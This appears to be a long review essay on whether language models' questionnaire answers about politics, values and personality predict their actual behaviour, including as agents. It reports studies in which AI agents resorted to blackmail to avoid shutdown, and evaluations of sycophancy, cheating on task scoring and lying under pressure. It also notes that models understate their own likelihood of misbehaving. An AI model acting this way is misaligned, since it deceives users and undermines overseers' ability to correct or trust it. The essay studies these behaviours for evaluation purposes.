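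Suppose a model favours immigration in a survey, then writes a speech against it because a user asked for one. The speech doesn't contradict the survey, just as a speechwriter's work doesn't show how the speechwriter votes. A weak correlation between survey answers and writing of this kind would therefore be weak evidence against the survey.

But obedience doesn't fully explain which side a model takes. The neutral prompts in IssueBench don't tell the model to take a side, yet each model was consistently positive or negative on between 91 and 111 of the 212 issues. How fully a model obeys can also indicate its own leaning. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote entirely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote entirely critical ones when the prompt was negative (a correlation of −0.65). GPT 5.4 mini likewise leaned further when helping the supporter of immigration than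 when helping the opponent. That could be a tendency of the model, or the prompts in favour could have been more forceful, a possibility Chalkidis didn't check.

Prompts meant to be neutral can still push a model to one side. Chalkidis compared the realistic prompts with templates filled in with a fixed phrase. For climate change, the neutral phrase referred to "the appropriate policy response", which may suggest that a response is needed. When neutral writing requests used this phrase, GPT 5.4 mini leaned towards urgent action by 1.56 points, compared with 0.06 for the realistic neutral prompts. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, its responses averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with realistic prompts.

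Most of the difference came from climate change and the war in Ukraine, and Chalkidis tested only two models with newly written phrases, so the size of the effect doesn't transfer to IssueBench. But some of IssueBench's neutral phrases raise the same concern. For example, an essay about "helping the homeless" is likely to be favourable whatever the writer thinks of any particular policy.

The kind of prompt used would determine whether a survey appears to predict behaviour. If GPT 5.4 mini strongly supported climate action in a poll, its essays from the template prompts would seem to confirm the poll, while its essays from the realistic prompts would seem to contradict it. The realistic prompts are a better guide to what users will read, since three human judges found them about as believable as real prompts and more believable than the templates. But a nearly neutral essay doesn't prove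 that the model has no lean, because a civil servant with firm views can also write a balanced briefing.

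## Do stated values predict a model's choices and actions?

A model's decisions may be a better test of its survey answers than essays it writes on request. If a model ranks honesty above loyalty and then covers up a colleague's mistake, its ranking was a poor guide to its conduct. Researchers use "stated preferences" for the ranking a model gives when asked, and "revealed preferences" for the ranking they infer from its choices.

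In most of these studies, a model chooses between described actions, which is still close to answering a questionnaire. Some studies attach a consequence to how well the model does a task, and a few give it tools and record what it does.

### Choosing between described actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as equality and social power. They used 132 scenarios, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. For each value in each scenario, a language model wrote one action that fits the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. One action that fits social power was to choose the whole family's health care provider and make sure everyone complied. The tested models rated their agreement with each value and, in a separate prompt, picked one of the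 two actions.

The "alignment rate" between ratings and actions ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures look worse than they are. The rate is an F1 score, which measures agreement on one category of answer and ignores the cases where both answers fall in the other category. Shen and colleagues coded rejection of a value as 1 and acceptance as 0, and F1 normally scores the category coded 1. Suppose a model accepts the value in both tasks in 80 cases out of 100, rejects it in both in 8, and contradicts itself in 12. It is consistent 88% of the time, but

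F1 = (2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 12) ≈ 0.57

GPT-4o-mini's stated values agreed with its choices in 84.5% of the 7,392 combinations of value and scenario. But it accepted most values in both its statements and its choices, so the two would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Its statements therefore helped predict its choices, though much less than that rate of agreement suggests.

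*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas from 3,000 Reddit posts about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. Two language models wrote possible responses for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these responses into 15,000 four-option questions. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, answered these questions and a standard 40-item values questionnaire. Forty-seven Americans also completed the questionnaire and each answered a little over 100 of the scenario questions. The answers gave two profiles of ten numbers, one for stated values and one for how often respondents chose the action matching each value.

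The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them means little because each is based on only ten values. The 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79. When the prompt named a value and asked for the action that best expressed it, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the weak link in models.

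In the scenarios, the ten models made nearly identical choices. Every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues conclude that training has given the models the same values. Some options may also have been better advice than others. If the security option is to build up savings and the power option is to threaten a colleague, any sensible adviser will choose the savings. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average human profile, which fits this explanation but would fit equally well if the models were predicting what most people would recommend. In either case, the models' choices differ too little for a questionnaire to predict the differences.

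### How the answer options change the gap

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, found an even weaker link. They took 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI and wrote 3,000 dilemmas for an AI system. In one, the system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and each value gets a rating from its wins and losses, as chess players do.

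The researchers measured stated preferences by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare pairs of values in the abstract, with questions such as "Which is more important to uphold". The resulting rankings correlated negatively with those revealed by the models' choices, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Privacy ranked 14th of 16 in both models' stated preferences but first in their choices.

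*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models and varied the answer options. When models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two differed widely across models. The correlation rose for many models when they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, with those answers left out of the ranking, but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

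The first change probably helped because forcing a model to choose can record a preference it doesn't have, as may have happened with GPT-4o's ranking of countries. Leaving out neutral answers keeps the stronger preferences, which are more likely to show up elsewhere.

Allowing neutral answers can also leave very little to rank. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 95% of them has only six pairs left. In the abstract questions, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral nearly every time, and their few remaining choices were a poor basis for a ranking. The near-zero correlations therefore show that many models don't put one value above another when allowed to stay neutral, not that they act against their values.

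Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it might work harder for the one it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, the models preferred saving elephants to saving cockroaches, and rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

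The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese, all as competition entries. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

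Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the one written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Texts written for a preferred outcome also did no better than texts written with no outcome offered.

Three further comparisons show that the test could have detected an effect. Texts written after an appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time against texts from the same prompt without it, so the models had room to improve and the judges could notice. Texts from prompts that called the model "world-class" won 61.2% of the time against those from prompts that called it "skilled". When the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, the texts won only 40.5% of the time against those with no cause attached, so the models didn't ignore the consequences.

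Developers had probably trained models to oppose the harmful causes, and the drop in quality may be a result of that training. Still, the drop means the study can't support the claim that outcomes never affect a model's work. The study does show that finer differences in a model's ranking, such as those between nationalities, don't affect the quality of its writing. That is reassuring for anyone worried about the ranking, but it doesn't prove that the preferences are unreal, since a conscientious translator who cares more about elephants than cockroaches may still translate equally well for a charity that helps either one.

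Preferences might matter more when a user asks for a recommendation. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five models from two companies. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked which of the two a user should give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the amounts had correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 with the models' stated preferences. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

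The preference questions and the requests for advice were in separate conversations, so the models weren't just repeating an answer they could see. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own rankings. The result is good evidence that a stated preference can carry over to advice on the same subject, which would affect users who ask for such advice.

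The link almost disappeared when Slama's group measured performance instead. The models answered yes/no questions about short passages, and correct answers would supposedly win money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Preferences also had no detectable effect when the models used tools for web research tasks and hacking challenges, but that test used only ten recipients and five runs per task, so it could have missed a small effect.

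### Asking a model what it would do

A researcher could also ask a model to predict its own behaviour instead of inferring it from the model's values. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, sycophancy (giving in to the user), ability, cheating on how a task is scored, misuse and lying under pressure, and misconduct by agents. The study had twelve entries: six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, these three each tested with and without extra reasoning.

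Each evaluation measures the rate of a behaviour under many conditions. The sycophancy test, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and each condition is a different academic subject. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar selected the best version of each question on one part of the data and scored it on the rest, so badly chosen wording is unlikely to explain a poor result.

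They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour. The table shows the average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| What the prompt contained | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
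|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When given only a description, the models predicted their own behaviour so poorly that the predictions were almost useless. Presenting the situation as a conflict between the model's stated values raised the correlation only to 0.09. Part of the problem was that models denied they would ever show the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to a user on any subject, and a constant prediction scores zero. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour partly avoided this and raised the correlation to 0.22.

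Showing the models the exact questions improved their predictions, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general as when they were asked about themselves. The scores were 0.28 and 0.24, a difference too small to be reliable. The models also used their own records no better than another model did. When the prompt included a model's measured behaviour under other conditions, its own predictions reached 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's reached 0.28 from the same data.

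A null result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing special to know about itself. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 44%. The share was about 4% on the ability test, where models find the same subjects hard, and about 97% on evaluations of whether agents follow policies. The models failed to predict their own behaviour even where they differed most from each other.

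Predictions made from the exact questions still correlated weakly with behaviour (0.12) after the researchers controlled for the average behaviour of other models. But this correlation could come from interpreting the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Across all the evaluations, the models' answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

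The models consistently predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when the prompt included the exact questions. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on the ability test. The larger models weren't detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions within narrow limits, but it also changed the behaviour they were meant to predict.

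A model can describe itself fairly well by drawing on knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave, just as it can match a poll by drawing on knowledge of public opinion. If it does so, its statement "I would not lie to a user" is a prediction about AI assistants in general, adjusted in the model's favour.

### From questionnaires to agents

An AI agent is a language model inside a scaffold, software that feeds it information, carries out its commands with tools, and often gives it memory. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers about described scenarios are unlikely to represent how such agents behave. The work they criticize includes *Utility Engineering* and Chiu's dilemmas.

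They point out that anyone who infers safety from such answers assumes both that the answers generalise from the bare model to the same model inside a scaffold and that behaviour generalises across the situations an agent will meet. They focus on the first assumption and give four reasons to doubt it.

1. The inputs differ. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A real agent would see a long stream of chat messages, files and emails, one of which mentions an update, and nothing would point out that there was a decision to make.
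2. The outputs differ. The questionnaire offers a few ready-made options, while an agent builds its actions from many small steps that may each look harmless.
3. An agent gets feedback and adapts over a long interaction. A questionnaire usually takes one answer.
4. The scaffold changes how the model processes information, for example by making it plan or by giving it access to stored notes.

These differences are real, but the argument holds only if they also change the behaviour that the questionnaire is about. Some of the evidence concerns ability, and an agent that can do more may still have the same priorities. In one cited study, for example, a model with access to tools had 27.3% accuracy on questions about dates and times, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them.

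Their evidence on harmful requests is more relevant. Models that usually refuse such requests in a chat often carry them out when they run as agents. Their evidence also includes an experiment in which agents from all leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases for some. This shows that agents can behave very badly, but showing that stated values failed to predict this behavior would also require questionnaire answers in which the same models said they wouldn't do it.

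Even if a questionnaire doesn't predict how often agents misbehave, it could still predict which models misbehave more. Chiu and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the priorities revealed in their dilemmas by 28 models with scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Models that gave more weight to privacy were safer (a correlation of 0.51), and those that gave more weight to care were less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with HarmBench scores, when about one would be expected by chance. HarmBench covers different risks from the dilemmas, so this is evidence that priorities generalise across situations. But HarmBench doesn't require models to act as agents, so the result doesn't show whether priorities predict behaviour in scaffolds.

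Blandfort and Pawar evaluated models both as agents and with ordinary prompts, so their data allow a more direct check. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.01 and 0.08 on the two tests of whether agents follow policies, and at 0.19 on a test of serious misconduct by agents. The correlations were also low without a scaffold, at 0.03 for sycophancy and 0.02 for cheating on how a task is scored. These figures support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's conclusion that such answers are no guide to how agents behave, but not their explanation, because the answers also failed to predict behaviour without a scaffold.

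Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the first assumption an open empirical question. To settle it, researchers would have to give the same models a questionnaire and a matching task with tools, and vary only the scaffold.

### When prediction succeeds

Blandfort and Pawar cite five works as showing that stated preferences or values can predict behaviour in particular settings: *Utility Engineering*, the studies by Slama's and Chiu's groups, a study of value rankings by Hua and others, and *AI Wellbeing* by Ren and others, which is about the "functional pleasure and pain" of AI systems. That description fits Slama's donation results well but Chiu's study less well. The priorities that predicted HarmBench scores in Chiu's study came from choices in dilemmas, and in the two models that also stated their priorities, the statements pointed slightly the other way.

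The value rankings didn't come from a questionnaire either. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, started with models' replies to 43,960 chat requests, each of which brings two values into conflict. They gave each value a strength θ, so that the probability of value A winning over value B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Grok 4 had a strength of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", a difference of 7.10, so dramatic craft should win almost every time. For GPT-4.1 mini the difference was 1.73, so dramatic craft should win about 85% of the time.

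The fitted strengths predicted between 62.4% and 88.1% of replies the researchers had held back, depending on the model. For four models with high accuracy, an AI auditor then held longer conversations designed to bring 20 pairs of values into conflict. The rankings predicted better than chance which value would prevail, especially when the difference in strength was large. Hua and colleagues had chosen pairs with large differences, so the result may not hold for closer pairs. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values generally didn't reduce refusals, apart from one result for Grok 4 that could be chance.

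In economic games, too, a language model's choices predict its behaviour better than its answers do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. One set of estimates came from 15 standard tests of preferences, and another from play in three games about shared resources and risks. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play, but a behavioural model fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. The behavioural model also allowed for short-sighted planning and random errors, so that the researchers wouldn't mistake a bad move for a selfish one.

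A model's statements can predict its behaviour better when they are about that exact behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* reports that models' answers to personality questionnaires don't reliably predict what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questions were too broad, since general traits predict specific behaviour only weakly in people too. They compared items like "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with statements about what the model intended to do in a particular task, such as flipping cards carefully in a card game. Eleven models answered both kinds of item and did four tasks measuring risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias.

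When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific answers correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 on the first three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. The best broad traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. On implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that stated a firmer intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this reversal as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. However, a developer who took the stated intention at face value would be misled about how the model behaves.

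The correlation between answers and behaviour also varied widely between models. Over all four tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, a model can match its behaviour to the answers it has just given. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for most models. It disappeared for sycophancy, where behaviour depends heavily on the immediate prompt, but remained for honesty and implicit bias, where the models behaved similarly in every conversation. Assigning the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent across conversations, but their behaviour did not change accordingly. Chatbot users rarely begin with a questionnaire, so the results from separate conversations are the ones that apply to them.

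## Which survey designs would support a stronger claim?

Some proposals for improving surveys of language models use better questions, and others make the answers more consistent. A few test whether the results change when the thing the survey is meant to measure changes.

### Better questions

The makers of the Political Compass Test have published little about how they developed it, and some of its propositions are loaded. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with political statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have documented and used for decades. The paper treats an ideology as a stable set of connected ideas, so by that definition a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no ideology.

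GPT-4 rewrote each of 89 statements twice, once keeping the meaning and once reversing it. Faulborn's group combined the three versions with ten ways of asking, and nine of the ten let the model answer in free text. A classifier then labelled the answers from 11 models as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. It closely matched human labels when it was confident, but the researchers had to discard about a third of the data where it wasn't. They calculated each model's lean as

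lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

where net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, a net agreement of 0.6. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement is −0.2 and its lean is −0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so a habit of agreeing looks like neutrality.

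GPT-3.5 was closer to the centre on the World Values Survey statements, which are better documented, than on the Political Compass. But the answers still weren't stable. The base version of a small Llama model leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its "opinion" and strongly right when it asked the model to "respond". The study also didn't test whether the leans affect anything else the models write.

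*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) replaced abstract questions with everyday dilemmas. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Unusually, the researchers also tested the scenarios on people, asking 65 Vietnamese respondents to answer ten World Values Survey questions and three scenarios for each question. If a scenario measures the same value as the question, a person's answer to the question should predict their choice in the scenario.

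Six of the ten values passed at least one of two statistical tests of this link, a correlation and a regression, and only homosexuality passed both. The correlations were 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for children's independence. Abortion passed only the regression. Trust was the sixth, but its correlation was −0.30, so people who expressed more trust apparently tended to choose the less trusting option. That leaves at most five values with support in the expected direction.

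Even a perfect result would have validated the scenarios for people, not for models. On Didenko and colleagues' STONIC benchmark, models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median correlation of 0.04 with the same models' free-text responses to situations. Dang's group also read the models' choices from the probabilities of "A" and "B", so the problems of forcing a choice and reading it from the first token remain.

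### Steadier answers

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) introduces Questionnaire Modeling, a method that puts a partly completed questionnaire in the prompt. The model sees how one member of the Swiss parliament answered 60 political questions and predicts that member's answer to another. The researchers repeat this for up to 192 members and define bias as the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of members who answered yes.

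They then paraphrased each of seven target questions 50 times. The table shows how much the bias scores of four tuned models varied across the paraphrases, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | No examples | Random answers | A member's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
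| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Random answers stabilized the responses of the smallest Llama model and GPT-3.5 about as well as real answers did, probably because any examples indicate what kind of reply to give. Real answers helped the largest model much more than random ones did, but they also contain information about the member's views. That model predicted 88.8% of the members' answers correctly, compared with 61.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

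This makes the score a poor measure of the model's own view. If 52% of members say yes and a model predicts every member perfectly, its bias is zero whatever its own answer would be. Haller and colleagues say they don't aim to measure an "inherent" bias. The method is more useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because base models rarely answer "yes" or "no" without examples. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 70B overestimated by 21 points the share of members who think a child is best off with one parent at home full-time. After tuning, it underestimated that share by 26.5 points.

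The World Values Benchmark, which Johnson developed on Google's LaMDA and PaLM models in 2022, averages over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question. It also corrects for a model's preference for certain answer labels, such as "very important". Johnson describes the correction in two ways. One divides the model's probability for each label by its default preference for that label. The other also inserts human survey data:

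adjusted probability ∝ raw probability × (human share / model's default share)

The second version can create a match with the human data even when the model ignores the question. Suppose the model gives three labels its default probabilities of 70/20/10, and the human shares are 50/30/20. The default probabilities cancel out, which leaves the human shares as the adjusted answer. Dividing by the default alone would give an even split, which isn't copied from the human data.

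The benchmark's more useful contribution is its validity argument. Johnson asks researchers to write down the value they want to measure, the question that elicits it, the number that indicates it and every assumption in between, and then to collect evidence for each step. This exposes weak points such as the ten-point scales, which Johnson reduced to two options because the models couldn't spread their answers sensibly over ten. But Johnson counts agreement with human surveys as evidence, and a model could also produce that agreement by predicting public opinion well. This matters less for Johnson, who aims to describe outputs and holds that models have no values of their own.

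### Cheap checks on simulated opinions

A researcher who uses a model to stand in for people can look for impossible answers before paying for a human survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks for such answers in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* In an earlier version (2025), they explain the checks with a task in which models answer as men or women and rate how much harm a claim could do to particular groups.

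The consistency check tests whether a model's overall average lies between the averages of the groups that make it up. If a model gives a rating of 3 as a man and 4 as a woman, a rating of 4.5 as an average person fails the check. In the 2025 version, Mistral Large failed on all four divisive topics, including abortion and illegal immigration.

The other check compares the answers with what experts expect. Men and women should agree about a claim like "A circle is round" and differ about abortion. GPT-4's answers as a man and as a woman did not differ significantly on either, while those from all three versions of GPT-3.5 differed on both. The 2025 paper also checked stability across updates. When GPT-3.5 answered as a man, its ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about two points between two releases.

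In the 2026 version, none of the nine models passed both checks, even when the researchers fine-tuned models or put examples in the prompt. These checks are an easy way to reject a bad simulation. Passing them would show much less than failing them does, because a table of men's and women's average ratings would pass, and a model that exaggerates stereotypes could meet the experts' expectations.

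### Training a known belief into a model

Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if changes in the attribute it measures cause changes in its scores. Researchers can test this directly on a model with public weights by training a known belief into it and then giving it the survey. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, but with beliefs about the self rather than political opinions.

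The researchers used six beliefs from a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, they trained a separate version of each of ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief. The models then completed an inventory written by clinicians, which offers six replies to each situation, one for each belief. The main analysis used 60 items on matters outside the training, such as how a person copes with a setback or explains it.

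On average, the trained belief's share of choices rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this shift. The inventory also partly distinguished the beliefs. Among choices with the same positive or negative tone as the training, 46 to 52% went to the trained belief, compared with 33% expected by chance. "Unlovable" was an exception, because training on it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

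Behaviour changed for two of the three pairs of beliefs. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained as incapable replied "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained as capable. Models trained as worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than those trained as worthy. Training models as unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour.

This is the best evidence so far that a questionnaire can pick up a disposition in a model. But the choice of questionnaire mattered, because on standard rating scales the training made scores more positive or negative without separating worth, connection and competence. A researcher who used only those scales would have noticed a negative self-image but could easily have named the wrong belief.

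Inventory answers also shifted for reasons other than the model's own trained reactions. Stating the belief in the prompt shifted the answers of untrained models by 6.7 to 21.4 points, so a score could come from either a trained belief or an assigned role. Wu's group also trained three models on the same sentences, presented as the thoughts of another person, called Sam. The models' answers about themselves still shifted by 15 to 17 points, which is most of the 19 to 22 point shift produced when the sentences were their own replies.

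An intervention test for political opinions would need to control for the model's knowledge of other people's views. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the everyday reactions of people who support a policy, and another on invented news reports that most people support it. If the survey answers shifted equally in both copies, the survey couldn't distinguish the model's own view from its knowledge of other people's views.

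### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to show that one release of a chatbot favours stricter gun laws in the United States. The claim has to be precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. For example, the researcher could claim that, with default settings and no persona, the model supports stricter laws more often than it opposes them, both when a user asks for its view and when it does related tasks.

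The researcher chooses 20 gun policies, such as waiting periods, licences and bans on certain weapons. For each policy, one statement proposes a stricter law and another proposes a looser one. People known to disagree about guns answer the statements first, and the researcher drops any statement that they don't answer differently.

**Wordings and runs.** Five paraphrases of each statement give 200 prompts, and five runs of each give 1,000 answers. More runs would add little. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. The reason is that answers about the same policy resemble each other. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

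design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per policy and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 answers per policy and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 20.6, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 49 independent ones. Doubling the number of runs adds less than one to that figure, while doubling the number of policies doubles it.

The model can answer in its own words instead of choosing from fixed options. A classifier then labels each reply as supporting stricter laws, opposing them or taking no side, and the researcher checks the classifier against human readers. If 45% of replies support stricter laws, 15% oppose them and 40% take no side, the lean is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. The researcher sets the smallest lean that would count, say 0.20, before seeing any answers. The researcher can also run a separate forced-choice version, with the options in both orders,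 to check for a lean behind neutral replies, but a lean that appears only in that version supports a weaker claim.

**Comparison with public opinion.** In other conversations, the researcher asks the model to forecast how Americans would answer, and checks the forecasts against polls taken after the model's training cutoff. Accurate forecasts are compatible with the claim as long as the model's stated view doesn't depend on them. To test this, the researcher adds an invented poll to some prompts, showing an unexpected majority for or against a policy. If the claim is right, the forecast should change a lot and the stated view much less.

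A test of behaviour could have the model grade student essays about a gun bill in an invented country, each in a new conversation. The essays come in pairs that argue for and against the bill with equally strong invented evidence, and readers on both sides of the gun debate have judged them equal in quality. Nobody asks the model to take a side, so obedience can't explain a difference in grades between essays for and against the bill. Because one task may be a poor test, the model also advises undecided users on how to vote on local gun measures.

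| Part of the design | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Opposite statements | The model usually agrees with both the stricter and the looser law |
| Wordings and policies | The lean changes sign between paraphrases, or its 95% interval across policies includes zero |
| Unforced answers | The lean is below 0.20 |
| Invented poll | The stated view moves about as far as the forecast |
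| Essays and voting advice | The model doesn't favour the stricter side, or favours the looser one |

If only the model's essays and advice go against the claim, the researcher can still say that the model expresses support for stricter laws when asked. If the model favors stricter laws under one wording of a question and opposes them under a paraphrase, even that statement is too strong. Passing every test would support the claim that this release of the model is disposed to favor stricter laws.

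### What do modest uses need?

An audit that measures whose answers a model's output resembles can omit much of this design. It doesn't need the invented poll, because the resemblance is equally real whether it comes from a view, from memory or from knowledge of public opinion. The model's answers must still depend on the content of the questions and match the group's answers more closely than an even split across the options would.

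The audit also has to show that the differences it reports are larger than the noise, for instance by using Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio. Didenko and colleagues advise reporting the mix of topics and question types behind any score. An audit of what users will read should use typical requests instead of a questionnaire.

Simulated respondents also have uses that require no claim about a model's beliefs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) separates exploratory research from research that tests a hypothesis. In exploratory work, a model can help researchers find confusing instructions or choose between designs before people take part. Testing a hypothesis on simulated people alone is much riskier. The paper cites a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also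 produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

For hypothesis tests, Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which uses a smaller human sample to correct a larger simulated one. Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated respondents say yes to a question. The researcher also surveys 500 randomly chosen people, of whom 55% say yes, and simulates the same 500, of whom 60% say yes. The simulation is 5 points too high for these 500 people, so the researcher subtracts 5 points from 62% to get a corrected estimate of 57%. If the model predicts people badly, the estimate becomes less precise, but the correction still removes the average error.
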